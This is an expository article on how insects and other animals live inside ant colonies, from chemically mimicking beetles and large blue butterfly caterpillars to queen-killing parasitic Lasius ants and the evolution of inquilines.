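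The cockroaches from *Acromyrmex* nests also tended to carry less scent than those from *Atta* nests, and workers of both ant species attacked them less. Nehring and colleagues take this as support for the idea that ants respond to what is added to the colony odour and hardly to what is missing from it. On this view, a worker reacts to an unfamiliar compound or to too much of a familiar one, so an animal with very little scent gives it nothing to react to. Carpenter ants, for instance, attacked nestmates that carried a single foreign compound.

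The cockroach evidence for this is modest. The difference in scent fell just short of statistical significance, and the comparison involves only two species, which may differ in other ways that matter to ants.

Beetle larvae in army ant nests are a more striking case. *Eciton* army ants live in the American tropics, raid in large groups and move between temporary nests. For *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts* (2021), von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues placed guests one at a time among 300 to 400 workers from the guest's own colony and counted contacts and attacks for three minutes. They scored each guest's match to the colony odour from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (an identical blend).

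Adults of the rove beetle genus *Vatesus* scored about 90, yet workers were aggressive in 15 to 19% of their contacts with them. Larvae of the same species scored only about 30 to 55, but workers were aggressive in 1% of contacts or less. The larvae had contact with ants often, averaging between 56 and 79 contacts in three minutes, and the ants usually didn't react to them.

The larvae carry very small amounts of hydrocarbons, which may be why workers overlook them. Long bristles also cover their bodies and could keep ants off, and the larvae don't dash away as the adults do. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

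The silverfish results are harder to explain if ants react only to added compounds. Isolation removed most of the silverfish's hydrocarbons and added none that the researchers could detect, but workers attacked them more. The isolated silverfish may still have had enough scent for workers to notice, but in the wrong proportions. Or their behaviour may have given them away, because they fled from ants more often than the others did, and quick movement may itself provoke attacks. Losing part of a borrowed odour evidently has a different effect from having almost no odour from the start.

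### How much does odour explain?

The silverfish and *Sceptobius* experiments show that some guests fare worse when their odour changes, but not that odour explains why ants treat one guest species better than another. To test that, researchers have compared many guest species of the same hosts.

In *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles*, von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2018) compared two kinds of beetle from one colony of *Eciton burchellii* in Costa Rica. Each specialist lives with a single army ant species and has an ant's narrow waist and long legs. The generalists, from the genus *Tetradonia*, live with several army ant species, look like ordinary rove beetles and prey on the ants. The researchers watched 46 specialists and 14 generalists for one minute each among about 100 workers.

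The specialists had 37 contacts a minute with the ants on average and often exchanged grooming with them. Their odour could barely be separated in a statistical test from that of larvae and of small and medium-sized workers. The generalists had the same compounds as the ants, but in smaller amounts and less accurate proportions. They mostly hid in cracks and had only 3.5 contacts a minute.

Workers attacked neither kind of beetle, though they attacked ants of another *Eciton* species about six times a minute. So the generalists' poorer match did them no harm in this test. But 14 beetles with 3.5 contacts each make only about 50 contacts, and the same researchers saw occasional attacks on generalists at other times. Beetles that match the ants more closely also live more closely with them, but this doesn't show which causes which. A beetle that constantly touches ants will probably pick up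 their odour, and one that already smells right can touch them safely. The researchers think both kinds take their odour from the ants, the generalists perhaps while handling their prey, but they did not test this.

The *Vatesus* larvae were part of a much larger comparison, which included the counts from the 2018 trials. Von Beeren and colleagues tested 314 guests of 29 species with six species of *Eciton*. Workers were aggressive in 988 of 18,036 contacts, or about 5%, and killed none of the guests. How closely a guest's odour matched its host's had no clear overall effect on how often workers attacked it.

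Size had a clearer effect. Workers attacked 5 of the 55 guests that weighed less than 0.3 milligrams and 40 of the 51 that weighed more than 3 milligrams. The effect remained when the researchers analysed the share of contacts that turned aggressive, which accounts for the possibility that large guests meet more ants. Ants may not notice very small animals, or may not recognise them as something to attack.

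Treatment also varied with body shape. Workers rarely attacked the ant-shaped beetles, the tiny flies or the larvae. They mostly attacked ordinary-looking rove beetles and guests with a protective shape, such as a hard shell or a teardrop-shaped body that slips through an ant's mandibles. Protective shapes probably don't provoke ants in themselves. Many of the teardrop-shaped guests run when they meet an ant, and the running may set off the chase. Guests with protective shapes also have less need to avoid attacks, because their bodies protect them.

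Wasmann suggested that some beetles evolved to look like ants because ants check a guest's shape by touch. An ant-like body has evolved at least 12 times in one subfamily of rove beetles, so it must have some advantage, but these trials can't show that the advantage is deceiving ants by touch. The ant-shaped beetles, the flies and the larvae were each a group of close relatives, so the ants could have been responding to any other trait that a group shared.

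Odour did matter within some of these groups. Among the ordinary-looking rove beetles, a closer match went with fewer attacks. *Tetradonia laticeps* had an average match of only 38, and workers were aggressive in 23% of their contacts with it. *Tetradonia marginalis* had an average match of 74, and workers were aggressive in 5% of contacts. Among guests with a protective shape, a closer match went with more attacks, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

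The comparison may also understate the importance of odour, because the researchers collected guests that were already travelling with a colony and tested them with workers from that colony. The sample therefore excluded guests that had failed to get in or that the ants had already killed. An accurate odour might be essential for joining a colony even if it explains little about which established guests get bitten.

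Experiments that change a guest's odour avoid this problem, but their results also differ between species. The spider *Sicariomorpha maschwitzi* lives with the same *Leptogenys* army ants as the Malaysian silverfish. According to von Beeren and colleagues, workers did not attack the spider even after experimenters reduced its chemical resemblance to them, and it remained well integrated in the colony. Something else must protect the spider, whereas the silverfish depends on the odour it acquires from the ants. Most guests of red wood ants don't match their hosts' odour, perhaps because the ants' nests, which are large mounds of plant material, give them many places to hide.

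## Getting fed: caterpillars raised in place of the brood

The caterpillars of the large blue butterflies gain nearly all their weight inside ant nests, some by eating the brood and others by getting workers to feed them.

These butterflies belong to the genus *Phengaris*, which older papers call *Maculinea*, and their hosts are red ants of the genus *Myrmica*. *The Microbiome of the Maculinea-Myrmica Host-Parasite Interaction* sorts the five European species by how their caterpillars feed in the nest. *P. arion* (the large blue) and *P. teleius* are predatory and eat ant brood. *P. alcon* and *P. rebeli* are cuckoo species, which workers feed mouth to mouth. *P. nausithous* apparently feeds both ways.

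### From the flower to the ground

In all five species, the female lays her eggs in summer on the flower buds of particular plants: wild thyme or marjoram for *P. arion*, marsh gentian for *P. alcon*, great burnet for *P. teleius*. The plant has to grow where the right ants forage, because the caterpillar will not travel to find them. Patricelli, Barbero and colleagues (2015), in *Plant defences against ants provide a pathway to social parasitism in butterflies*, propose that the plant can guide the female. Ants around its roots provoke it to release defensive compounds into the air, which she may detect.

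The caterpillar eats flowers and seeds for two or three weeks. After its third moult it drops to the ground. A *P. arion* caterpillar weighs only about 1.3 milligrams at this point.

Wild *P. arion* caterpillars stay below the food plant and expose themselves in the evening, where *Myrmica* workers forage and when most of them are out. This makes a *Myrmica* worker over a hundred times more likely to find them than an ant of another genus. Wild caterpillars do not wander off or follow ant trails into the nest, although observers reported both behaviours in predatory caterpillars kept with the wrong ants.

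### Getting carried in

A worker usually picks up a cuckoo caterpillar within minutes, but a predatory caterpillar may need an hour or more, during which it offers the ant a secretion from a gland on its back. Sala, Casacci and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics*, suggest that the caterpillars' odour explains the difference, since ants adopt a caterpillar faster when its hydrocarbons match theirs more closely.

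Akino, Knapp and colleagues described this chemical mimicry in *P. rebeli* in 1999. Testing whether a caterpillar makes the compounds itself requires sampling it before it meets an ant. For *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants*, researchers therefore collected gentians with eggs on them, waited for the caterpillars to leave the plants, and washed off their hydrocarbons within six hours. These caterpillars carry a simple mixture that weakly resembles the odour of *Myrmica* ants in general. In south-western Europe, the closest match is to *Myrmica schencki*, in whose nests *P. rebeli* survives best there.

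The best evidence that the chemical match matters comes from comparing populations. Nash, Als and colleagues found in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* that *P. alcon* exploited colonies of two host species more easily where its surface chemistry was closer to theirs. Host populations that evolve a different odour therefore gain an advantage.

But a weak match is enough to get a caterpillar into the wrong nest. In the field, *Myrmica* species other than *M. schencki* pick up 68 to 88% of *P. rebeli* caterpillars, yet 95 to 100% of the butterflies that emerge a year later come from *M. schencki* nests. Most adopted caterpillars are therefore in nests where they will probably die, and this difference in survival must arise from what happens after adoption.

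### A second odour inside the nest

Researchers looked for that explanation by rearing *P. rebeli* caterpillars for three weeks with *M. schencki* or with one of two unsuitable hosts, *M. sabuleti* and *M. rubra*. They then compared each caterpillar's hydrocarbons with those of the workers tending it. Contrary to expectation, caterpillars in the unsuitable nests matched their ants more closely (78% and 73%) than those with *M. schencki* did (42%).

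The researchers then kept some caterpillars away from ants for four more days. The odour of those from *M. schencki* nests did not change. In the other two groups the match fell to 52% and 56%, which suggests that these caterpillars had picked up their earlier odour from the ants. The isolated caterpillars also carried six compounds that caterpillars lack before adoption and could not have got from the unsuitable hosts. Five of the six occur on *M. schencki*.

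*P. rebeli* seems to use both kinds of chemical mimicry. It picks up some of the colony odour by contact, as the Malaysian silverfish does, and after adoption it also starts to make compounds typical of its proper host, *M. schencki*. These compounds may help it in an *M. schencki* nest, but they would mark it as a stranger in another nest, where it seems largely to suppress them.

Caterpillars in the nests of non-host ants do not all die at once, and their survival depends on the condition of the colony. Elmes, Wardlaw and colleagues (2004), in *Food stress causes differential survival of socially parasitic caterpillars of Maculinea rebeli*, attribute the difference in survival between host and non-host nests to food shortage. A trial in a well-fed laboratory colony could therefore make an unsuitable ant species look like a good host.

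An established caterpillar can sometimes survive a change of host. In experiments reported in *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly (Phengaris alcon)*, *P. alcon* caterpillars lived for several weeks with a new ant species that had taken over their nest. Some died, but far fewer than die when their usual host first adopts them. Over longer periods, whole populations have changed hosts. *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants* (Thomas, Elmes and colleagues, 2013) describes regional forms of *P. rebeli* that have diverged in how they exploit ants, although they look identical and the available genetic markers could not separate them.

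### Sounding like a queen

Workers treat an established cuckoo caterpillar better than their own larvae, and rescue it first when experimenters disturb the nest. *M. schencki* queens react to a *P. rebeli* caterpillar as if it were a rival queen. Barbero, Thomas and colleagues (2009) had found no chemical reason for these reactions, so in *Queen Ants Make Distinctive Sounds That Are Mimicked by a Butterfly Social Parasite* they asked whether sound could explain them.

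*Myrmica* ants make sounds by rubbing a scraper on one part of the body against a ridged file on another. Electron microscopy showed that both structures differ between queens and workers, and recordings from a tiny microphone in the nest showed that the sounds differ too. Workers took up a guarding posture in response to recorded queen sounds but not to recorded worker sounds.

The researchers then recorded *P. rebeli* caterpillars and pupae. A computer could distinguish these sounds from those of queens and workers, but they were closer to the queens'. According to *Caterpillars Make Noises Like Ants*, a journal's summary of the work, the pupae's sounds made workers stand guard just as queen sounds did. A pupa cannot move or beg for food, so guards are useful to it until the butterfly emerges.

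Sala and colleagues extended the test to a predatory species. They worked at a wet meadow near Turin where *P. alcon* and *P. teleius* both live with *Myrmica scabrinodis*, so different hosts could not explain differences between the butterflies. They recorded caterpillars of each species before and after adoption. For the playback, they put ten workers in a small box with two speakers under a thin layer of soil. In one set of trials, one speaker played an insect's sounds and the other played white noise. In another, the two speakers played sounds from different insects. They ran 81 ten-minute trials with nine colonies.

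The ants showed more interest in every insect sound than in white noise, and they never reacted with alarm or aggression. They mostly walked onto the speaker or felt it with their antennae. Sometimes they stood guard on it or dug at the soil above it, as ants do to free a buried nestmate. They responded most strongly to the sounds of queens and adopted *P. alcon* caterpillars, with no significant difference between the two.

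Before adoption, workers responded slightly more to the sounds of *P. teleius*, the predatory species, but after adoption they responded much more to those of *P. alcon*, the cuckoo. This fits what each caterpillar needs. *P. teleius* has to hold a forager's attention through a long adoption, but once inside it hides in remote chambers and comes out to raid the brood. *P. alcon* is carried in quickly and then needs workers to feed it for months.

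Loudness may account for much of this result. Adopted *P. alcon* caterpillars were about 4 decibels louder than queens, and adopted *P. teleius* about 8 decibels quieter. The researchers played each sound at its natural volume, so the trials cannot show whether the ants responded to the pattern of the sound or to its loudness. Playing all the recordings at one volume would separate the two. The playbacks show that sound alone can change what workers do, but not whether a silent caterpillar would lose its privileges. Odour probably contributes as well. *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis* found that surface compounds alone did not account for how ants responded to another ant-associated butterfly of the same family.

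### Do caterpillars copy the ants' rhythm?

De Gregorio, Sondej and colleagues studied the timing of these sounds in *Rhythmic Signaling of Ants and Butterflies With Varying Degrees of Myrmecophily* (February 2026). They analysed 56 recordings, each from a different animal, covering two kinds of ant and nine butterfly species. The butterflies ranged from species with no ties to ants to species that depend on them completely.

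Both ants and caterpillars produce trains of short pulses. The researchers measured the time from the start of each pulse to the start of the next, and compared each interval with the one after it:

r = t₁ / (t₁ + t₂)

If the two intervals are equal, as with a metronome, r is 0.5. If one is twice as long as the other, r is about 0.33 or 0.67, a pattern the researchers call double meter. They then counted how often r fell close to these values and how often just outside them.

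All the groups had many equal intervals, but only the ants and the caterpillars most dependent on ants also had significantly more double meter than chance would produce. This is suggestive, but the caterpillar result rests almost entirely on five *P. alcon*, which supplied 5,263 of the group's 5,404 ratios. The other three caterpillars in the group were *Plebejus argus*. Species with weak ties to ants showed a similar tendency, but it was not significant.

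Other features of the timing fit mimicry less well. The tempo of the highly dependent caterpillars did not differ significantly from that of the ants, but neither did the tempo of species that have little or nothing to do with ants. *P. alcon* also paused longer between trains than *Myrmica* ants did, and caterpillars in every group had a more regular rhythm than the ants.

The recordings show a rhythmic pattern shared by caterpillars and ants, but the researchers did not play any rhythms to ants. They would need to play altered rhythms to show that ants respond to the pattern. The University of Warwick press release *bug beats caterpillars use complex rhythms* nevertheless quotes De Gregorio as saying that by matching the ants' beat, caterpillars "can convince them they belong".

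### What a nest can support

A caterpillar usually spends about 11 months in the nest, though some stay for 23 months. *P. arion* grows there from 1.3 mg to an estimated 173 mg, so over 99% of its final weight comes from eating ant brood.

*P. arion* caterpillars eat the brood in an efficient order. In laboratory nests, they chose the largest larvae available, although they could also eat eggs and small larvae. In late summer the largest larvae are about to pupate, which would put them out of the caterpillar's reach. The smaller ones keep growing until the caterpillar eats them in late autumn or spring. The caterpillar also stays dormant longer than the ants in spring, losing 6% of its weight while the ant larvae gain 27%.

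Even so, a colony loses about 230 of its largest larvae for each butterfly it raises, and only a nest with at least 354 *M. sabuleti* workers can supply that many. On one site, researchers estimated that 85% of the nests were too small to produce a single butterfly and that only 5% could produce two or more.

An ant nest can support more caterpillars of a cuckoo species than of a predatory one. In the laboratory, *Myrmica* nests supported six times as many of the cuckoo *P. rebeli* as of the predatory *P. arion*, and field data show the same pattern. This is because food is lost at each step of a food chain. Ant larvae use up much of what workers feed them, so a caterpillar that eats larvae gets only what they have turned into flesh. A caterpillar that takes the workers' food directly avoids that loss. Cuckoo caterpillars may also eat a little brood, mostly before their first winter.

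The colonies at the meadow near Turin give an idea of what this means in practice. Sala and colleagues put them at 200 to 500 workers on average. If each brood-eating caterpillar needs 354 workers, and each cuckoo caterpillar needs a sixth of that, or 59, the nests could raise these numbers of butterflies:

| Workers in the nest | Brood-eating caterpillars | Caterpillars fed by workers |
|---|---|---|
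| 200 | 0 | 3 |
| 350 | 0 (just short of 1) | 5 |
| 500 | 1 | 8 |

This rough calculation applies figures for *P. arion* and *P. rebeli* to nests of another ant, *M. scabrinodis*, and assumes that those nests have as much brood and food per worker. But it shows why predatory caterpillars are so sensitive to nest size. Over the normal range of nest sizes at this site, a nest could nearly always raise at least one caterpillar of a cuckoo species, but often none of a predatory species.

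### When too many caterpillars enter

Workers keep adopting caterpillars even when their nest cannot support more. Researchers followed 376 *P. arion* caterpillars in 151 wild nests, about 2.5 per nest, at a site where most nests could not support even one. Deaths were especially common in nests where workers had adopted more than two.

The caterpillars in such a nest all eat from the same supply of brood until it runs out, and many starve in the autumn. Ecologists call this scramble competition. Because no caterpillar gets a protected share, a nest that could have raised one butterfly may raise none. Cuckoo caterpillars face contest competition, in which some get enough food and the others go without, so an overcrowded nest can still produce butterflies.

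A single *P. arion* caterpillar often did better than expected from the nest's size. It seldom finishes the brood before spring, when *Myrmica* colonies are competing for nest sites. Workers with no brood left often abandon the nest and leave the caterpillar behind. A neighbouring colony may then move in with its own brood, which the caterpillar can also eat. *P. arion* withstands starvation exceptionally well, so it can wait for a new colony to arrive.

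Brood-eating caterpillars also risk being attacked by workers in nests that have a queen. Thomas and Wardlaw (1990), in *The effect of queen ants on the survival of Maculinea arion larvae*, found that nearly three times as many caterpillars died in nests with a queen as in nests without one. When a queen is present, workers attack large larvae that would otherwise become new queens. A *P. arion* caterpillar passes through the same size range, usually within ten days of adoption, and workers attack it as they would a future queen. Adopted cuckoo caterpillars, by contrast, benefit from sounding like a reigning queen.

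Being fed by workers supports six times as many caterpillars as predation does, but it has drawbacks. A cuckoo caterpillar has to satisfy workers every day for most of a year, and it generally depends more strictly on one host species or even on local populations of it. A predatory caterpillar can hide between meals, so it can manage with a poorer disguise. However, the predatory *P. arion* has narrow requirements of its own, which British conservationists discovered almost too late.

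### How Britain lost the large blue

*P. arion* declined in Britain for decades, and at first people blamed butterfly collectors. Naturalists had long known that it needed wild thyme and red ants, but their efforts to protect it failed. They did not know that one species of red ant mattered far more than the others.

The ecologist Jeremy Thomas worked this out at the butterfly's last British site, on Dartmoor, where he measured egg-laying and survival at every life stage each year from 1972 to 1978. By 1976 fewer than 40 adults remained. Thomas's results, still unpublished then, suggested that the deaths that mattered most occurred while the caterpillars lived with ants, that the butterfly depended on *Myrmica sabuleti*, and that this ant thrived in very short turf. He looks back on the work in *Fifty Years’ Research on the Large Blue Butterfly* (2026).

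Turf height matters because long grass shades the soil and cools the ants' nests, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Readers' wildlife photos* (2025). When grazing declines, a meadow can keep its thyme and still have red ants, but species that are worse hosts replace *M. sabuleti*. Female butterflies still lay eggs and worker ants still carry caterpillars home, so the problem becomes visible only when too few butterflies emerge the next summer.

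Even a small butterfly population needs many ant nests. On a site where 10% of *M. sabuleti* nests can raise one butterfly and 5% can raise two, a hundred nests produce at most about 20 adults, and only if every large nest adopts exactly the right number of caterpillars. A population of 40 adults would need some 200 nests close to its food plants, and in practice many more, because ants adopt caterpillars regardless of the size of their nest.

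The butterfly became extinct in Britain in 1979. Thomas's explanation came too late to save it, but later studies across continental Europe confirmed his results.

### Reintroduction

The explanation also implied a remedy, restoring short turf and *M. sabuleti* before bringing in butterflies. Researchers began releasing large blues from Sweden in 1983. Three decades later, Thomas, Simcox and Meredith called the early success "tenuous". In Devon and Dorset, Thomas and Wardlaw found that transferred caterpillars were more likely to survive in *M. sabuleti* nests without queens.

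By 2008 the large blue butterfly lived at 30% more sites than in the 1950s (British Ecological Society, *Return of the Large Blue butterfly*). It has since had its best British summer in 150 years (New College, Oxford, *Emeritus Fellow leads large blue butterfly to best summer in 150 years*). The restored meadows have also helped other rare species, including the shrill carder bee, one of Britain's most endangered bumblebees (Gardens Illustrated, *Record numbers of previously extinct Large blue butterflies now breeding in UK*).

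The restored sites also provided a large test of Thomas's account. In *Densities of the endangered large blue butterfly Phengaris arion vary by 100-fold*, Thomas, Meredith and Simcox (2025) used measurements of egg-laying and survival to predict how many butterflies each of 19 sites could support. The predictions closely matched counts made over 43 years, which covered up to 33 consecutive generations at a single site. The best site held 129 times as many butterflies per square metre as the worst.

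Of the seven quantities in the model, the three that best explained these differences all described how common and healthy *M. sabuleti* was. The density of its nests mattered most. Weather caused fluctuations 10 to 100 times smaller than the differences between sites, and even severe drought had a modest effect. The extreme drought of 1976 may have hurt the already tiny population on Dartmoor, but these results make it unlikely that bad weather caused the long decline.

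The evidence is observational because nobody randomly assigned sites to good or bad management, but the same explanation accounts for the extinction, the recovery once managers restored the ant's habitat, and which sites did best afterwards. Collecting doesn't explain any of the differences between restored sites.

Conservationists are now bringing the butterfly back elsewhere. *Endangered Butterfly Returns After 50 Years* (Saccone, 2026) reports that they released caterpillars in July 2026 at Jydelejet in Denmark, where the species had disappeared in the 1970s. The first adults from that release could emerge in summer 2027 if enough caterpillars ended up in large nests of the right ant.

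## Replacing the queen: ants that live off other ants

Parasitic ants breed inside the host's nest and the host's workers raise their young, whereas a large blue caterpillar leaves the nest as a butterfly and breeds outside. Parasitic ants have an advantage over beetles and caterpillars because they already resemble their hosts as eggs, larvae and adults. Their main obstacle is the host queen, whose eggs compete for the workers' care.

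*Multi-queen breeding is associated with the origin of inquiline social parasitism* (Dahan and Rabeling, 2022) describes three main ways of life for parasitic ants. The queen of a temporary parasite takes over a nest, and the host workers raise her first brood. A slave-maker starts its colony in the same way, but its workers then raid neighbouring nests for more brood. An inquiline has few or no workers of its own. It spends its life in the host's nest, usually leaves the host queen alive, and produces mostly new queens and males.

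### Temporary parasites: a queen killed by her own workers

A temporary parasite queen needs host workers only until her own daughters can replace them, but she has to get rid of the host queen. In several species the invader bites off the host queen's head. For most species nobody knows the method, because it happens underground. Early in the twentieth century, naturalists recorded *Lasius* workers killing their own queen but didn't know why.

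In November 2025 Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka described a cause in *Current Biology*. Shimada and Tanaka, amateur ant keepers in Tokyo, made the observations at home. Takasuka, a biologist at Kyushu University, came across a blog post Shimada had written in 2021 and offered to help publish it. Shimada had put a newly mated queen of *Lasius orientalis* into a colony of *L. flavus*. Tanaka did the same with a queen of *L. umbratus* and a colony of *L. japonicus*.

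Each invader first needed the colony's odour. The keepers housed her with a few host workers and cocoons, and one night was enough for her to pick it up, according to Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025). Takasuka says the workers would otherwise have attacked her at once. In the wild, parasitic queens seem to collect the odour themselves. Daniel Kronauer, an ant biologist at Rockefeller University, says in Live Science's *Nothing but a nightmare* that people sometimes see them outside host nests, chewing on workers and grooming themselves with the workers' chemicals. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* describes queens of another temporary parasite climbing onto host workers and rubbing them before invading. How *L. orientalis* queens get the odour in the wild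 is still unknown.

Once both queens were inside, most workers ignored them and some even fed them, Weisberger reports in *Scientists uncover an ant assassination scheme*. After some hours the *L. orientalis* queen reached the host queen, bent her abdomen forward and sprayed her with fluid. The workers began to attack their own queen, and the invader retreated. She came back to spray about 15 times in 20 hours, and the attacks grew fiercer each time. After four days the workers had torn their queen apart. The *L. umbratus* queen sprayed only twice, and the workers in that colony killed their queen within half a day.

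The workers' bites, not the fluid, probably killed the queens. The researchers infer this from how the attacks intensified with each spray, according to a fuller Japanese account, Kyushu University's *社会寄生性ケアリ 2 種はホストワーカーに実母である女王の殺害を強要する* (2025).

The reason the fluid has this effect is less clear. It smells of formic acid, but nobody has analysed it. Kronauer points out that ants often spray intruders with formic acid, which alerts their nestmates, so workers would take a queen covered in it for an intruder. Takasuka also thinks the acid hides the queen's own odour.

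One of Shimada's observations complicates both explanations. In a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *This Parasitic Ant Uses Mystery Goo to Turn Colonies Against Their Queen*, he wrote that the workers attacked only the queen, although the spray had presumably hit some workers too. She may have received much more of it. Takasuka has suggested testing synthetic formic acid, which would show whether the acid is enough by itself. Comparing it with a strong-smelling substance that ants don't use as an alarm would help to separate the two explanations.

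A takeover can fail even after the invader gets in. Shimada saw workers bite the *L. orientalis* queen when she sprayed, which is presumably why she fled each time. If the host queen survives, the workers go on raising her brood. Killing the host queen doesn't guarantee success either, because workers may accept the new queen without adopting her young, according to Christine Johnson of the American Museum of Natural History, quoted in Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*.

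Weisberger describes two takeovers, one by each species. Both succeeded, and the workers raised the invaders' young. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does, especially in wild colonies, where the invader has to find her own disguise.

*L. orientalis* and *L. umbratus* probably evolved the method separately, since temporary parasitism arose twice in *Lasius* and the two species come from different origins. Even related parasites can differ in how they remove the queen. Takasuka notes in Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) that queens of *L. reginae*, a relative of *L. umbratus*, throttle the host queen themselves.

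The host colony dies out slowly. The *L. orientalis* queen began to lay about ten days after the killing, and her first 300 young appeared after three months, according to Tomma (2025), in *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother*. The *L. flavus* workers raised her young until they died, and after about a year the nest held some 3,000 workers, all hers.

### Slave-makers: raids on the neighbours

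The workers of *Polyergus breviceps*, an ant found in the United States, don't forage, feed the brood or clean the nest. Ants of the genus *Formica* do this work for them. *Polyergus* workers raid *Formica* nests and carry pupae home. The stolen pupae have not yet learned a colony odour, so they become workers that treat the raiders' nest as their own.

Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps*, compared enslaved and free-living colonies of one host, *Formica altipetens*. Enslaved workers sharing a nest varied more in their genes and odour than workers in a free-living colony, probably because the raiders take pupae from several neighbouring colonies each season.

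The raids have to continue because enslaved workers die and leave no replacements. A temporary parasite can stop using its hosts once its own workers can run the nest, but *Polyergus* never produces workers that can do this.

Slave-making ants harm many colonies. The colony that a slave-maker queen takes over loses its own queen, as it would to a temporary parasite. Each neighbouring colony that is raided loses part of its next generation of workers but keeps its queen, who can lay more eggs. A single raid is therefore much less harmful than a takeover, though a slave-maker colony can raid the same neighbourhood year after year. In some species, the stolen workers kill the slave-makers' brood.

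### Inquilines: living beside the host queen

*Myrmica karavajevi* has no workers. Its queens live in colonies of other *Myrmica* ants, most often *M. scabrinodis*, which also hosts the large blue butterflies near Turin. Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021), in *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*, found that the parasite uses odour and sound to gain acceptance from its hosts. Host workers rescue its pupae before their own brood, as they do with cuckoo caterpillars, which have evolved similar ways of getting this treatment.

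As long as the host queen lives, she supplies the workers, so the parasite gains little from producing its own. Every egg that becomes a queen or a male can carry the parasite's genes to another nest. Some workerless parasites get rid of the host queen even though this arrangement depends on her.

*Acromyrmex argentinus*, the rare South American parasite of leafcutter ants, seems to be one of them. Rabeling and colleagues found that it probably doesn't tolerate the host queen and that it reproduces in a single burst. These traits fit together because, without a host queen to produce new workers, the parasite can raise its young only while the existing workers live. The young queens and males mate with their own siblings, and the species is highly inbred across its range.

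An inquiline that spares the host queen does the least damage of these parasites, because the colony loses labour and food but can go on producing workers. Temporary parasites and queen-killing inquilines both end the host's line in that nest. A temporary parasite replaces the host colony with a working colony of its own species, but a workerless inquiline that kills the queen leaves no source of new workers, so the nest will soon be empty.

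### Why parasites are often relatives of their hosts

In 1909 the Italian entomologist Carlo Emery noted that social parasites tend to be closely related to their hosts, a pattern now known as Emery's rule. In the strict version of the rule, parasite and host are each other's closest relatives.

Parasites use related hosts partly because related ants need similar food and conditions and respond to similar signals. In the *Lasius* takeovers, for example, Takasuka thinks the spray works only if both species treat formic acid as a sign of danger. These similarities make relatives convenient hosts, but they don't explain where the parasites came from.

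There are two rival explanations for how inquilines evolved. One is that they split off within the host population. Many ant colonies have several queens, and a queen in such a colony can cheat by producing only new queens and males while the others produce the workers. Her descendants might eventually become a separate species.

The other explanation is that inquilines descend from ants that were already parasites, though at first only occasionally. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued for this in 1971. He assumed that a parasite could not become a separate species while living alongside its host, presumably because the two would keep interbreeding. Its ancestors must therefore have been able to live alone, so they could diverge elsewhere and exploit the host when the two met again.

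The explanations predict different family trees. If a parasite split off from its host, the two should start out as closest relatives. If it came from another lineage, its closest relative should be another parasite or a free-living species other than its host.

Ant family trees support both. Inquilines have arisen at least 40 times, and Dahan and Rabeling list *Acromyrmex*, *Myrmica* and two other genera in which the evidence favours a split within the host species. In *Pseudomyrmex* and *Temnothorax* it favours descent from a separate lineage. *Multiple Convergent Origins of Workerlessness and Inbreeding* reports that workerless species evolved several times within *Myrmoxenus*, a genus that was already parasitic, which is a clear case of parasites giving rise to other parasites. Slave-making may also have evolved from parasitism. *Phylogenomics of palearctic Formica species suggests a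 single origin of temporary parasitism* (Romiguier, Rolland and colleagues, 2018) uses the *Formica* family tree to trace a path towards it. Outside the ants, *Phylogenetic tests reject Emery's rule in the evolution of social parasitism* (Lopez-Osorio, Perrard and colleagues, 2015) found that the rule fails for yellowjackets and hornets.

Evolutionary trees can also be misleading, because a parasite that split off from its host may later move to another host species, or its original host may divide into several species. *A. argentinus* now lives with at least four host species, so it can't be the closest relative of all of them.

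Another sign that inquilines began as cheating queens would be that their hosts tend to have several queens per colony. Dahan and Rabeling found this in 82% of 51 host species, compared with 55% of 280 other species. Related species often share traits, so the researchers also counted separate evolutionary changes. Lineages with several queens accounted for 33 of the 41 changes involving hosts, compared with 45 of the 71 involving non-hosts.

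That difference is modest, and it only just reached significance in a one-sided test. It also doesn't settle the origin question, because colonies that accept extra queens of their own may be easier for any parasite to enter.

### Queen-like mutants of the clonal raider ant

Wilson's theory has another problem. If inquilines evolved by stages, they should usually have part-time parasites among their closest relatives, but most seem to have evolved directly from free-living ants. In *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*, Trible, Chandra and colleagues (2023) found a way this could happen.

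The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, has no queens. Its workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into near-copies of themselves. Researchers studying the species noticed a few ants with wings in their laboratory colonies, though it normally has none. To find out whether upbringing was the cause, they swapped eggs. Eggs from winged ants all became winged ants, even when normal ants raised them, and eggs from normal ants all became normal ants.

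The mutants resemble the small queens of workerless parasites. In two related species, queens are on average 16% and 22% longer than workers, but the mutants are only 4% longer than normal raider ants. Even at the same body size, the mutants have larger eyes and more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries than normal ants.

The mutants also behaved more like parasites. They laid about twice as many eggs as normal ants, 0.43 a day against 0.19, and did less of the foraging. In mixed colonies, mutant scouts started an average of 1.5 raids for food, while normal scouts started 6.75. All-mutant colonies sent out raiding parties less than half the normal size.

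A colony can't support many mutants. All of them survived to adulthood when they made up a tenth or less of the pupae, but only about 50% did when they made up more than half, and many died while struggling out of the pupal skin. As long as they were a minority, their extra eggs roughly balanced their losses, so their share of the colony held steady.

The genetic evidence suggests that all this began with one event. The researchers compared the genomes of two mutants and 15 normal ants and found 400 single-letter differences that consistently separated the groups, 364 of them on chromosome 13. Normal ants carry two different versions of one stretch of this chromosome, while the mutants have two copies of the same version. The stretch contains 186 genes and may be part of a supergene, a block of neighbouring genes inherited together.

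Only nine of the differences were new mutations. About 1.6 are expected per generation, so the mutants were probably about six generations old. That leaves little time for gradual change, and the researchers saw no intermediate forms.

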